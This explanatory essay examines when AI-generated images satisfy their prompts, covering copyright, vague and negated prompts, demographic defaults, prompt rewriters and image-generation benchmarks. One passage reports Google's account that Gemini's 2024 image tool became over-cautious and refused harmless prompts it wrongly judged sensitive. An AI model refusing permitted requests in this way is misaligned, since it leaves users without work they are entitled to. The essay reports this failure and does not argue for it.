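In a January 2025 report on AI and copyright, the US Copyright Office gave a more elaborate prompt to Google's Gemini and printed the result to illustrate how little a prompt determines. According to *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect the output of generative AI only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements.

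The prompt asks for a professional photo of a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe". It then adds seventeen more phrases, including "foggy", "highly detailed wood", "medium shot", "8k" and "realistic". The Office reports that the image followed some of these instructions, and gives the cat with its glasses and pipe as an example.

The image did not show the wood the prompt asked for, which is a small violation. The phrase "highly detailed wood" is also ambiguous, because it might mean a panelled study or a forest. A picture with trees behind the cat and no panelling would satisfy the forest reading but violate the other. The Office took the phrase to describe the cat's surroundings, which fits either reading.

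The prompt left many details to the generator. The Office lists the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression. The image fills these in, at least if it shows them clearly. The Office also mentions any clothes the cat might be wearing under the robe. If the robe is closed, the image leaves those as open as the prompt does.

Some parts of the prompt are hard to satisfy. An image can show a cat reading a newspaper, but viewers can't tell whether it is Sunday's paper or Tuesday's unless the date is legible or the paper looks like a Sunday edition. "4k" and "8k" describe the file's resolution, and no file can have both. People who write prompts like this are probably just asking for a sharp picture, so it would be silly to reject every image because the two numbers conflict.

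The strangest thing in the picture is what the Office calls "an incongruous human hand" holding the newspaper. The prompt doesn't mention a hand, but it doesn't exclude one either. If the hand belongs to someone outside the frame who is helping the cat, the image has added a person, but the scene may still match the prompt. If it is the cat's own hand, the image arguably violates "realistic", although a cat that smokes a pipe while reading is already not very realistic. Either way, most people would call the hand a mistake. An image can satisfy every part of a prompt and still fill in a detail badly.

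The Office ran the same prompt again and got a very different cat. It treated the difference as further evidence that the user lacks control over the result, and concluded that with current tools prompts alone don't make someone the author of an image. The Intellectual Property Owners Association had argued against this kind of conclusion, pointing out that a user who asks for a city under water will get a city under water. These claims are compatible, because the association is arguing that S lies within D, while the Office is arguing that D is enormous and the user doesn't choose where in D the image falls.

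The Office quotes an example from the law professor Daniel Gervais that separates the two questions. Someone looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance may find one in a gallery. The picture fits her description, but that doesn't make her its author, or even mean that the painter was following her instructions.

### Does "a cat" mean exactly one cat?

If someone asks for "a cat on a sofa" and gets two cats on a sofa, grammar doesn't determine whether the generator filled in a detail or violated the prompt. A person with three cats can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether she has a cat, but it would be odd for her to say "I have a cat" and nothing more.

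Researchers disagree about how to treat a prompt that asks for "a cat". Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, give an AI judge a checklist in which "a cat" means exactly one cat. *APT* (2026) tells a language model to write a test for the number of objects only if the prompt "explicitly or implicitly specifies" a number, so the model has to decide whether "a cat" does.

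Chen and colleagues' rule gives the right answer for the sofa, but it is too strict for "a woman walking through a crowded market". An image in which she was the only woman in the crowd would be stranger than one with dozens of others. The prompt calls for one woman as the main subject and leaves the rest of the crowd open. Similarly, "a doctor talking to a nurse" calls for one conversation between two people, but other nurses could be in the background.

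The same checklist allows the image to contain elements that the prompt doesn't mention, as long as they don't contradict it. Applied literally to the prompt "a cat", the checklist rejects a picture of two cats because the number is wrong, but accepts a picture of a cat and an equally large dog. Someone who wanted one cat probably wouldn't prefer the picture with the dog.

A simpler explanation for both cases is that people usually name every main subject they want in a prompt but don't try to list everything in the setting. A second cat or a dog in the middle of the picture therefore conflicts with what a reasonable reader would take the prompt to mean, whereas a sofa under the cat doesn't. Chen and colleagues take a similar approach in another set of instructions, where they give the sofa as an example of a harmless extra and ask the judge to report unrelated things only if they dominate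 the scene.

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) are much less tolerant of additions in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*. One of their error categories covers elements the prompt didn't request. In their worked example, the prompt describes a mailbox shaped like a car, with a particular address on its sign. The generator FLUX.2 earned 44 of the 54 points available for following the description, losing 10 because the mailbox didn't look like a car. It then lost 17 points for errors, including 5 for extraneous things such as people, vehicles, signs or logos. Its final score was (44 − 17) / 54, or 50%. Without the penalty for extraneous things, it would have been about 59%.

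The disagreement is partly due to the prompts. Abdoli and colleagues used long, human-written descriptions of real photographs, and the AI judge could see the original photograph as well as the generated image. If someone describes a street in that much detail and doesn't mention a second sign, there probably wasn't one. But someone who types "a cat" gives no reason to think the cat should be the only thing in the picture. So the longer and more thorough a description is, the more reasonable it is to treat an extra object as a violation.

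### Vague words

With a word like "cosy", it can be unclear which scenes belong in D. Suppose someone asks for "a cosy living room" and gets a small room with a fire, two armchairs and bare concrete walls. The image shows the room clearly, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it is cosy. A wider view might not settle the disagreement, as it would settle whether there was a lamp on the doctor's desk.

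To allow for this, one can divide scenes into clearly cosy, clearly not cosy and borderline. The image satisfies the word if every scene in S is clearly cosy, and violates it if every scene in S is clearly not cosy. A windowless interrogation room with a steel table would violate it. The concrete living room is probably borderline, and there may be no correct answer until the requester says more about what she likes.

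Other words, such as "tall", can be uncertain in both ways. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that what counts as tall depends on a point of comparison, which may vary between countries. A picture of a doctor alone against a white wall also doesn't show how tall she is, because there is nothing beside her for scale. If the generator adds a door frame, viewers can estimate her height, but they can still disagree about whether she is tall.

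Vague words differ in how much they require of an image. Chen and colleagues tell one AI judge not to object to different interpretations of "a beautiful sunset", but tell another to check whether an image's mood matches phrases such as "dark and moody". Both instructions are sensible, because a sunset can be beautiful in many ways and few clearly aren't, whereas many pictures clearly aren't dark and moody.

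### Exact compliance

Elgin explains in *Compliance and Conjunction* that the philosopher Kit Fine has a stricter standard, under which an act complies exactly with a command only if every part of the act is relevant to the command. If someone says "Shut the door" and you shut the door and open the window, your act as a whole doesn't exactly comply, although the part of it that was shutting the door does.

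Fine's theory helps with an old puzzle about commands. If John opened the window, it follows that he either opened the window or burned down the building. But if you tell John to open the window, he can't infer that he may choose between opening it and burning down the building. Fine blocks the inference by requiring every act that complies with the inferred command to be part of some act that complies with the original one, and burning down the building isn't part of opening the window.

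Prompt rewriters need a similar safeguard. Every image that satisfies "a cat" also satisfies "a cat or a burning building", but a rewriter that made this change might lead the generator to draw a fire. It can avoid the problem by only replacing D with a smaller set. Chen and colleagues also instruct the language model to pick a definite value for each missing detail, but to describe it as one reasonable choice among several, not as a requirement. Otherwise it would be easy to confuse the rewriter's choices with the user's. For example, if the rewriter adds a steel desk and the generator draws an oak one, the image violates the rewritten prompt but still satisfies the original.

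Exact compliance seems to rule out far too many pictures. A generator can't draw a cat without giving it a pose, even if nobody asked for that pose. Fine could reply that drawing a curled-up cat is one way of drawing a cat, as shutting a door slowly is one way of shutting it, so the pose isn't an irrelevant extra. That is a good reply for poses, but it doesn't help with additional objects.

Elgin's own objection to Fine is about extras that can't be separated from the act. Jill tells Jack to fill a beaker with red liquid. He can only do this by pressing a button that fills one beaker with red liquid and half-fills another with blue. Jack seems to have complied, but no part of what he did consists only of filling a beaker with red liquid. Elgin concludes that any exact theory of commands will struggle with such cases.

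Pictures contain many details that their prompts don't mention. In an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, "a monkey cutting a cake" implies that the monkey is cutting it with something. The prompt doesn't mention a knife, but an image without any cutting tool would be wrong. It would be absurd for an exact standard to count the knife as an error, or the shadow of a cat sitting in bright sunlight.

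Fine's idea is still useful for thinking about complaints. A requester can object to the presence of anything the generator could have left out while still satisfying the prompt, but for what it couldn't have left out, she can object only to the version it chose. Willison, who asked for the horse riding the astronaut, could ask the generator to remove the road sign, but he could only ask it to make the horse a different colour.

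## Which added details are acceptable

Some added details are better than others, even when they all fit the prompt. Suppose someone asks for a doctor talking to a nurse and gets a picture in which both are wearing red clown noses. By the definition used so far, the image satisfies the prompt, because a doctor is talking to a nurse in every scene the image could depict. A steel desk would fit the prompt equally well, but almost nobody would complain about it.

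### What is true in a story

Readers of fiction have a similar problem. Arthur Conan Doyle never mentions how many nostrils Sherlock Holmes has, but it would be unreasonable to treat the number as open. In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis tried to explain why. He considered the possible worlds in which someone tells the Holmes stories as known fact. Holmes has two nostrils in some of these worlds and three in others. Lewis's first proposal was that a claim is true in a story if one of these worlds where it is true is more like the actual world than any where it is false. A third nostril would depart from reality without any basis in the stories, so Holmes has two.

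This proposal gives odd results for some stories. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that the murder weapon was a snake that could climb a bell rope. A zoologist later argued that the snake, which he took to be a Russell's viper, couldn't have climbed it, so on the first proposal Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis's second proposal replaces the actual world with the world as the author's community generally believed it to be. Conan Doyle's readers presumably saw nothing wrong with the snake, so on this proposal Holmes solved the case.

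Lewis didn't discuss prompts, but his two proposals suggest two ways to fill them in. If someone asks for "a Viking warrior", one way is to add details that match the actual world. The helmet should then be plain, because there is no good evidence that Vikings wore horned ones. The other way is to follow shared belief, which makes horns acceptable because many people picture Vikings with them. A museum would want the plain helmet, while a child planning a costume party might want the horned one.

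Lewis also thought that some questions about a story have no answer, such as what Inspector Lestrade's blood type is. The prompt seems to leave the doctor's sex open in the same way. Even in a country where most doctors are men, a world in which this doctor is a woman is no further from reality than one in which the doctor is a man. Lewis's account therefore explains what is wrong with the clown noses but doesn't settle the doctor's sex, age or skin colour. A novelist can leave these out, but a picture usually has to show them, and they are the kind of detail at issue in most disputes about defaults (what a generator tends to supply when the prompt doesn't specify).

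### Five rules for open details

Suppose 90% of the nurses in a country are women, and a generator receives the prompt "a nurse" 100 times. If it doesn't ask the user, it could follow any of five rules.

| Rule | What the 100 images would show |
|---|---|
| The most typical case | 100 women |
| The real-world distribution | About 90 women and 10 men |
| A deliberately varied set | About 50 women and 50 men |
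| The user's context | Nurses like the ones this user knows |
| As little commitment as possible | Masked nurses, seen from behind |

The most typical case is a sensible choice for a single picture because viewers will recognise it quickly. But if 100 pictures of nurses all use the typical case, every nurse will be a woman, even though a small minority of nurses are men.

The real-world distribution avoids this, but someone has to choose the population. Nurses in this country, nurses worldwide and nurses in 1950 would all give different proportions, and a two-word prompt doesn't indicate which to use. The real-world distribution can also be the wrong target. For example, a nursing college that wants to recruit more men won't want posters that match its current intake.

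Deliberate variety also needs a standard. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, score generators by how far their images depart from a uniform distribution, in which every category appears equally often. They use seven ethnic categories, so each would make up about 14% of the images, which is unlikely to match any country's population. They acknowledge that the right distribution depends on the context and remains an open question.

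In April 2026, Google announced in *New ways to create personalized images in the Gemini app* that Gemini could "automatically fill in the blanks" using information from a user's other Google apps, if the user had connected them, so someone could type "Design my dream house" without describing her tastes. Google first offered the feature to paying subscribers in the United States and later made it free for all eligible users there.

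One of Google's examples is a claymation image of "me and my family enjoying our favorite activity". The prompt refers to particular people, so without the context, a generator could satisfy it only by luck. With "a nurse", the context supports only a guess about what the user would like, and she may be asking for a picture because she wants something unlike what she already has. Google admits that Gemini might not pick the detail the user had in mind, and lets her see and replace the photograph the program chose.

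### The Gemini images of February 2024

Google's best-known failure with defaults came from applying variety to prompts that did not allow it. The company added image generation to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model, and stopped the app from making pictures of people about three weeks later. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke". According to Gizmodo (2024), the disputed images included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini also appeared to refuse to show white people. PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator Is Coming to Gemini* (2024) reports that requests for founding fathers and Catholic popes produced women and men of various races.

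Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president whose responsibilities included Search, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, and wanted it to work well for users worldwide. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity. But someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular cultural or historical setting, should get exactly that.

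Raghavan gave two causes for the failure. The tuning that made Gemini show a range of people didn't account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. He didn't explain how the tuning worked or discuss any of the historical images individually.

His distinction can be stated in terms of D, the set of scenes that make the prompt true. D for "someone walking a dog" includes scenes with people of every ethnicity, so images that vary the person's ethnicity stay inside it. D for "a white veterinarian with a dog" includes only scenes with a white veterinarian, so the same variety produces images that violate the prompt.

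The historical prompts differ from one another more than the complaints suggested. The founding fathers were particular people, so an image that shows other people instead has the wrong singular content. "A Viking" and "a German soldier in 1943" only specify kinds of people, and on a very literal reading a Black man could satisfy either. But a white soldier is the natural choice under both of Lewis's proposals, one based on the historical facts and the other on common beliefs about them, so an illustrator would need some reason to draw anyone else. "A pope" is less clear because it could refer to a future pope, who might well be Black, although church law would still exclude a woman.

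Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on the problem, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that the feature was returning with a new model, Imagen 3, at first for paying users and in English. Google said it had made technical improvements, used better evaluation sets and carried out red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). It still didn't allow photorealistic images of identifiable people, or any images of minors. Google didn't explain in the announcement how the new system would decide when to vary the people it showed. By April 2026, Google had loosened its policy on real people enough for Gemini to use photographs of users and their families.

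### One image and a hundred images

More recent results suggest that the original problem, too little variety, persists. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026 with the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". He ran each prompt 400 times on each model, producing 3,200 images, and used a face-analysis program to estimate the sex, race and age of the people in them.

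The program classified 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT's as men. It classified about 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian. The average estimated age was about 27 for Gemini and 32 for GPT, and children and old people were rare. Programs like this make mistakes, especially about race, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gender difference between the two models. Balestrio used the versions that Google and Microsoft offer to software developers, so the results may not apply to the Gemini and ChatGPT apps, which can add their own instructions.

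GPT drew men 99.2% of the time when asked for "a human being" but only 27.5% of the time when asked for "someone". The two prompts mean nearly the same thing and have nearly the same D, so what the user asked for can't explain the difference.

Each of these images could be a faultless response to its prompt. A young white woman is a person, so a user who wanted a picture of a person has no reason to reject the image. The bias lies in how often the images fall in one part of D, which no single image can show, just as no single toss can show that a coin is weighted. If a generator were equally likely to draw a man or a woman each time, the chance of getting 94 or more women in 100 images would be about 1 in 10²¹.

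Whether the bias also makes the images unfaithful depends on what the user asked for. A publisher who requests 100 pictures of "a person" for a children's book about humanity is asking for a set, and 100 pictures of young white women would be a poor response. But if 100 strangers each request one picture, nobody has asked for a set. They may all be satisfied, even though the websites where they post the pictures will still be full of young white women. The people with the most reason to complain are those the images leave out, and they didn't write any of the prompts. This is a serious objection to the generator, but it concerns fairness, and calling the images unfaithful would obscure who is being treated badly.

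Researchers also use sets of images to measure how reliably a generator gets a single image right. Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, collected four images per prompt from each of five generators and had two architectural historians mark each image as accurate or inaccurate. A set's score was the number of accurate images in it. This method can't measure diversity, which requires comparing the images with one another.

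### When a default overrides the prompt

Magrill and colleagues' January 2025 images also show that a strong default can lead to outright violations. A Doric column's capital, or top, is plain, while a Corinthian capital has carved acanthus leaves. The generators got Corinthian capitals right 95% of the time and Doric and Ionic ones only 5% of the time, often because they added Corinthian leaves and scrolls to the simpler designs. Magrill and colleagues attribute these errors to a general tendency to add too much ornament, which also helped the generators get Corinthian capitals right.

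Something similar can happen with people. *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, by de Groote and Riccio, records ten artists' attempts to get the people they had in mind out of Stable Diffusion 3. One artist asked for the owner of a café in Turin, looking tired after a long shift. When she specified a blonde woman, the owner was often smiling and posing, even though the prompt described her as tired. When she specified a Gambian or Latin American woman, the owner was unsmiling and absorbed in her work. The second version fits the prompt better, but the artist noticed that the model seemed to glamorise white women and associate Gambian and Latin American women with labour.

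Another artist kept getting white women for "a female AI research expert", so she added "Japanese" to a more detailed version of the prompt. The model then also made it dark outside the office window, which she took for a stereotype about overwork in Japan. De Groote and Riccio call such effects secondary biases. With ten participants and one model, the study can't show how common they are, but it does show that telling users to be more specific isn't a complete answer, because each detail they specify can change others they didn't mention.

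### What prompt rewriters add

In many current systems, a prompt rewriter decides some of the details that the prompt leaves open before the image generator starts. It follows instructions that the user normally doesn't see. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) includes the full instructions for its own model's rewriter.

They require the rewriter to keep every object, action and relationship that the user described. It may add reasonable visual details only to make the image concrete and coherent, and it must not introduce important new objects. If the prompt is already detailed enough, the rewriter should leave it mostly unchanged. It should also work out simple consequences. For example, if the prompt asks for a blackboard showing the answer to 2 + 2, the rewriter should specify a 4. These rules are sensible, and most of them amount to staying inside D.

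Another rule forbids words such as "maybe" and "or", so the rewriter has to choose specific details. One worked example turns "A family portrait" into a father, a mother, a teenage daughter and a young son in a sunlit garden. Another turns "A woman standing on a street" into a young woman with long dark hair and a beige trench coat. Both rewrites are compatible with their prompts, but a language model that learns to rewrite from these examples may well produce a lot of young women and two-parent families. The general instructions contain no warning about this, although a separate version for the OneIG benchmark includes a rule against beautifying or stereotyping people in realistic portraits.

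Park and colleagues tested whether hidden instructions of this kind increase bias. They gave eight generators 1,024 prompts, from bare occupations such as "A botanist" to long descriptions, and made ten images for each. In four of the generators, a language model reads the prompt along with standing instructions and passes an encoded version to the image network. These four produced more skewed results than the other four. Adding one personal detail to a prompt could also make other details more predictable. For example, "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

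The instructions seem to be only a small part of the cause. Removing them reduced the average score of one generator, Qwen-Image, from 0.902 to 0.890, on a scale where 0 is perfectly uniform and 1 is completely skewed. Replacing them with a fixed instruction to be fair made the results slightly worse on the simplest prompts. Park and colleagues got better results by having the language model first identify which stereotypes a prompt might trigger and then write instructions for that prompt, keeping whatever the user had specified. This reduced Qwen-Image's average to 0.844, which is still very far from uniform. The method also follows Raghavan's principle of varying only what the prompt leaves open.

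They also tried rewriting the prompts, with little effect on bias. One rewrite changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which shows what a rewriter shouldn't do. A pharmacist satisfies the new prompt but not the old one, and "diverse" describes the settings instead of the people.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object instead that rewriters infer too much. A language model that works only with text can add details that read well but look wrong or break the laws of physics. Given "a glass of water turned upside down", it may describe the water hanging in mid-air. When another prompt described an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table", the rewrite led to a picture with a coffee table in it.

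Their system, FaithRewriter, learns from pictures of such mistakes. A language model first rewrites a prompt as usual, and an image generator draws the result. A second model that can process images checks the picture against the original prompt. If the picture is clearly wrong, this model identifies the words in the rewrite that caused the mistake and writes a corrected version. The generator draws the corrected version, and a judge checks that the new picture fixes the mistake, preserves what the user asked for and doesn't introduce new errors. Only 35–45% of the prompts produced a pair of rewrites that passed every check. Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model to write rewrites like the corrected ones and to prefer them to the faulty ones. The trained model works from text alone.

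The main test of FaithRewriter used detailed prompts and ten questions about each image. With Google's Gemini answering the questions, images from the original prompts scored 62.1. A rewriter trained on ordinary rewrites raised this to 68.8, and FaithRewriter raised it to 74.8. One small language model with no special training reduced the score to 55.0, so a poor rewriter can be worse than none. In a separate study, 62 people ranked images from four versions of each prompt by faithfulness. FaithRewriter's average rank was 1.41, compared with 2.36 for the rewriter trained on ordinary rewrites and 3.55 for the original prompts. The gain was much smaller on GenEval, a public test with simpler prompts, where the score rose from 0.87 to 0.89.

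These results support the diagnosis for physical and spatial details, but they don't show that FaithRewriter avoids adding too much about people. If a rewriter turned every nurse into a young woman, the checks would find nothing to correct, because each picture would be physically plausible and contain a nurse. This kind of mistake appears only across many pictures, and Liu and colleagues examine them one at a time.

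### Visually ambiguous images and varied sets

Hutchinson and colleagues suggest two remedies, non-committal images and varied sets, and point out that a system can combine them. For the prompt "a boss", it could produce pictures of different people alongside stick figures and people with obscured faces.

An image that stays vague about details the prompt left open loses much of what the user probably wanted from a picture. A boss seen from behind doesn't suit a warm welcome page, and a stick figure violates any prompt that asks for a photograph. Hiding the face may not conceal much either, since hair, hands and clothes still suggest a person's age and sex. Vagueness works better in backgrounds, where a blurred street can leave the city unspecified without anyone minding.

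A varied set keeps the faces but requires an application that can show several images. Hutchinson and colleagues also ask how to measure diversity in a socially appropriate way and which possibilities the set should cover. The second question is difficult even with crude categories. The three genders and seven ethnicities that Park and colleagues use make 21 combinations, without counting age, disability or dress, and a set of four images can show at most four of them.

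Showing several different pictures has another drawback if the user needs only one. She has to choose it herself, and the variety disappears when she does. If people who ask for "a boss" see four different bosses and most pick the middle-aged white man, the pictures they use in their presentations will be about as uniform as before.

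## Prompts that say what must not appear

Someone who types "a desk without a lamp" wants a picture of a desk with no lamp. The word "without" can exclude anything that has a name, but pictures have no obvious equivalent. Some philosophers have drawn far-reaching conclusions from this difference.

### Whether a picture can be negative

Negation turns a true claim into a false one and a false claim into a true one, and each claim has only one negation. Mark Sainsbury argues that nothing works this way for pictures. An artist who has painted a desk with a lamp on it can also paint the desk bare, or with a candle in place of the lamp, but neither painting is the negation of the first. Tim Crane adds that people can deny what a painting shows only by using something else, such as the words "this is not what happened in 1492".

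Both are mainly interested in perception, which they think represents the world much as pictures do. They conclude that neither pictures nor perceptual experiences have propositional content. Crane, in *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, accepts that experiences can be accurate or inaccurate but denies that this makes their content propositional.

*Pictures Have Propositional Content* concedes much of this. Grzankowski grants that people can't depict a negative fact. They could agree that a "~" in the top left corner means that things are not as the picture shows, but the mark would be a symbol and not part of what the picture depicts. He also thinks it is a strain to say that a picture of a red cup depicts the cup as not green, because it would then also depict endless other things the cup is not. Similarly, an artist doesn't depict the non-existence of unicorns by leaving them out.

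But he denies that Crane and Sainsbury's conclusion follows, just as it wouldn't follow for the language with no word for fifteen. He also uses Crane's observation against him, arguing that if someone can negate what a painting shows by adding words, the painting must show a proposition, because only propositions can be negated.

Gregory, in *Pictures, Propositions, and Predicates*, takes a position between the two. He compares a picture to the incomplete sentence "_ is a boy", which is true of some people and false of others but is neither true nor false by itself. A photograph of a train likewise shows how things look from somewhere but doesn't specify where. A lawyer who presents it as evidence of what a particular railway line looked like at a particular time completes it, and the result is true or false and can be negated.

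This dispute matters less than it might seem for someone who wants a picture of a desk. Although the prompt contains the word "without", a picture of a bare desk can satisfy it even if the picture has no negative content, just as a picture of a cat satisfies "a cat or a dog" without depicting a choice.

### Why not cross the lamp out?

*Can pictures say no or not?* (2014) examined a set of advertisements and concluded, partly from a small pilot experiment, that images can express negation. The most familiar method is probably the red bar across the cigarette in a no-smoking sign. This example doesn't refute Grzankowski, since people have to learn what the bar means, as they would with the "~". Sainsbury also allows for such conventions.

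A generator could use the same method and return a desk with a lamp on it and a red cross over the lamp. Most viewers would understand the message, but the image would be a poor response, because the requester asked for a picture of a desk without a lamp and the cross doesn't remove the lamp. The crossed-out lamp would be a good response to "a sign telling staff not to put lamps on their desks", where the requester wants the message.

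An image can also leave out the lamp without showing that the desk has none. In a close-up of one desk leg, no lamp is visible, but the viewer can't tell what is on top of the desk. A view of the whole desktop, with bare wood where a lamp would stand, gives much better evidence that there is no lamp. Style also matters, because the artist of a quick pencil sketch may have left out the lamp along with the pens and paperwork, whereas an empty stretch of desk in a photorealistic image normally means that nothing is there.

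An image can also draw attention to the absence, for example by showing a clean ring in the dust and an unused cable where a lamp stood. "A desk after a burglar took the lamp" calls for traces like these. An image with them would also satisfy "a desk without a lamp", but that prompt doesn't require them.

### What is outside the frame

Even a clear view of the desktop doesn't prove that there is no lamp on it, because one could be behind the computer monitor. If the requester wants no lamp anywhere in the room, the picture can't prove that either, because one could be behind the viewer or just outside the frame.

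This is a problem for the definition of satisfaction used so far, which requires every scene compatible with the image (the set S) to be among the scenes that make the prompt true (the set D). Some scenes in S have a lamp out of sight, so the image leaves the prompt open. By the same reasoning, no ordinary picture could satisfy "a street without cars", since there might always be a car round the corner. This conclusion can't be right, because people ask for such pictures and are often happy with what they get.

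The definition can be repaired by limiting the prohibition to what the image shows. Let V be the set of scenes in which a desk is in view and no lamp is. An image satisfies "a desk without a lamp" if it meets two conditions:

- In every scene compatible with the image, a desk is in view and no lamp is (S ⊆ V).
- In at least one of those scenes, there is no lamp at all (S ∩ D ≠ ∅).

The first condition lets the requester ignore lamps that might be out of sight. The earlier image of the doctor and the nurse, where the frame cut off one end of the desk, now meets the requirement about the lamp. This seems right, since someone who wanted no lamp in the picture got what they asked for. But if an image showed a tall blurred shape that might be a lamp or a plant, it would still be unclear whether the image satisfied the prompt.

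The second condition rules out an image in which the lamp is out of view but its shadow falls across the desk, because every scene the image could depict contains a lamp. When a prompt explicitly covers what is out of sight, as "a tiger with thirteen stripes in all" did, the original definition should apply.

The prompt "an empty room" is a harder test. An image of a bare floor and three bare walls doesn't satisfy it under the original definition, because there may be a piano against the fourth wall, but does under the repaired one. An otherwise identical image in which a dark window reflects a sofa fails under the repaired definition too, since the sofa must be somewhere in the room.

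However, the repaired definition also accepts a view of one bare corner, which could belong to a fully furnished room. A letting agent who asked for an empty room would probably reject that picture, because she wants people to be able to see that the whole room is empty. The image has to show enough of the room for that, and how much is enough depends on what viewers can see in it. *Seeing depicted space (or not)* (2018) points out that empty space doesn't seem to have a look of its own, as a sofa does, and explains how people see it in pictures by developing Wollheim's idea that thought can affect seeing-in. If that is right, viewers who are thinking of an empty room may see the corner as part of one, which is another reason not to show raters the prompt first.

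The word "empty" also has to be read sensibly. Most people would still call a room empty if it had a radiator or a bare light bulb, but perhaps not if it had a single chair.

### How often generators include what the prompt excludes

Generators often fail such prompts in a much simpler way, by drawing the lamp in plain view. Two benchmarks from late 2026 measured this on a large scale.

In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) paired each negated prompt with a positive one. One pair asks for a tiger in a jungle clearing and for the same clearing without the tiger. Their benchmark, T2I-NSI, has 759,869 pairs, and they generated images for about 152,000 of them with each of three downloadable models: FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They also tested smaller samples on GPT-Image-1.5 (1,200 pairs),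 Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (717) and Midjourney v7 (228).

The sensitivity score is an automatic estimate of how strongly the tiger appears in the first image, minus the same estimate for the second. A perfect generator would score 1, and one that ignored the negation would score about 0. The three downloadable models scored between 0.020 and 0.038. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini scored about 0.09. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 was still about 3.5 times as sensitive as the downloadable models. Midjourney did no better than the downloadable models.

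These scores make the generators look somewhat worse than they are, because the automatic measure rarely gives either extreme. It left between 62% and 74% of the pairs unclassified because the excluded thing didn't register strongly enough even in the positive image. Gautam and colleagues therefore had nine people judge images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. On a representative sample of 600 pairs, the human judgments gave a clean success rate of 6.2%, compared with 0.5% for the automatic measure. The excluded thing appeared in both images in 59.8% of the pairs. In just 3 pairs, it appeared only when the generator was told to leave it out.

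When these models fail, they usually draw much the same picture whether or not the prompt contains a "no", and they rarely reverse the instruction. For the downloadable models, the two images in each pair started from the same random noise and were nearly identical by an automatic measure of similarity.

The wording also mattered. The models did best when the negated prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", which makes sense because "dirty" names something to draw. They did worse with "unlit" or "no streetlights", and worst with relations, as in "not on the table".

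Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, looked more closely at relations and at attributes such as colour and material. Their 4,800 prompts include "a non-red cup" and "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Every object named has to appear, so a generator can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Each prompt contains up to two positive statements and up to two negated ones, so researchers can compare the two kinds without making the prompt longer. The team tested eleven downloadable models or model versions, with four images per prompt.

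| Model | Correct with one positive statement | Correct with one negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7% | 31.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.8% | 43.9% |
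| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a different text encoder | 35.7% | 44.3% |

Nine of the eleven models did worse with the negated statement. FLUX.2-dev was the best at including what the prompt asked for, but it was well behind Janus-Pro-7B at leaving things out. The two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better with negation, probably because a model that often fails to draw a red cup when asked for one will also avoid red fairly often when told to. No model got more than 8.4% of its images right when the prompt contained two positive and two negated statements.

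The most common fault, accounting for 41.5% of all failed statements, was showing what the prompt had ruled out. The problem was clearest for colour, where the models got 85.0% of images right when the prompt asked for a colour and 31.3% when it excluded one. For "near" and "far", accuracy fell only from 45.8% to 43.2%, partly because the models were already poor at prompts that asked for these relations.

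To check their automatic scoring, Elfatairy and colleagues had 36 people label 600 images, three per image. The scoring program agreed with the majority verdict slightly better than individual people agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.72 against 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). The best AI judge did about as well, at 0.74, when asked whether the bench was wooden, but all eight AI judges agreed less with people when asked whether it was non-wooden. People also had difficulty with negation. All three gave the same answer for 88% of positive statements but only 70% of negated ones.

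NegT2IBench doesn't test prompts that exclude a whole object, so T2I-NSI is the better guide to the desk-and-lamp example. Neither benchmark includes the obvious control of asking for "a desk" and counting how often a lamp appears. The colour results suggest that mentioning a thing can make it more likely to appear, since a generator asked for just "a cup" would presumably not make most cups red. The benchmarks also don't cover the newest systems. OpenAI has released several image models since GPT-Image-1.5, and given how far ahead of the downloadable models that one was, its successors may well do better.

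### Why the lamp appears

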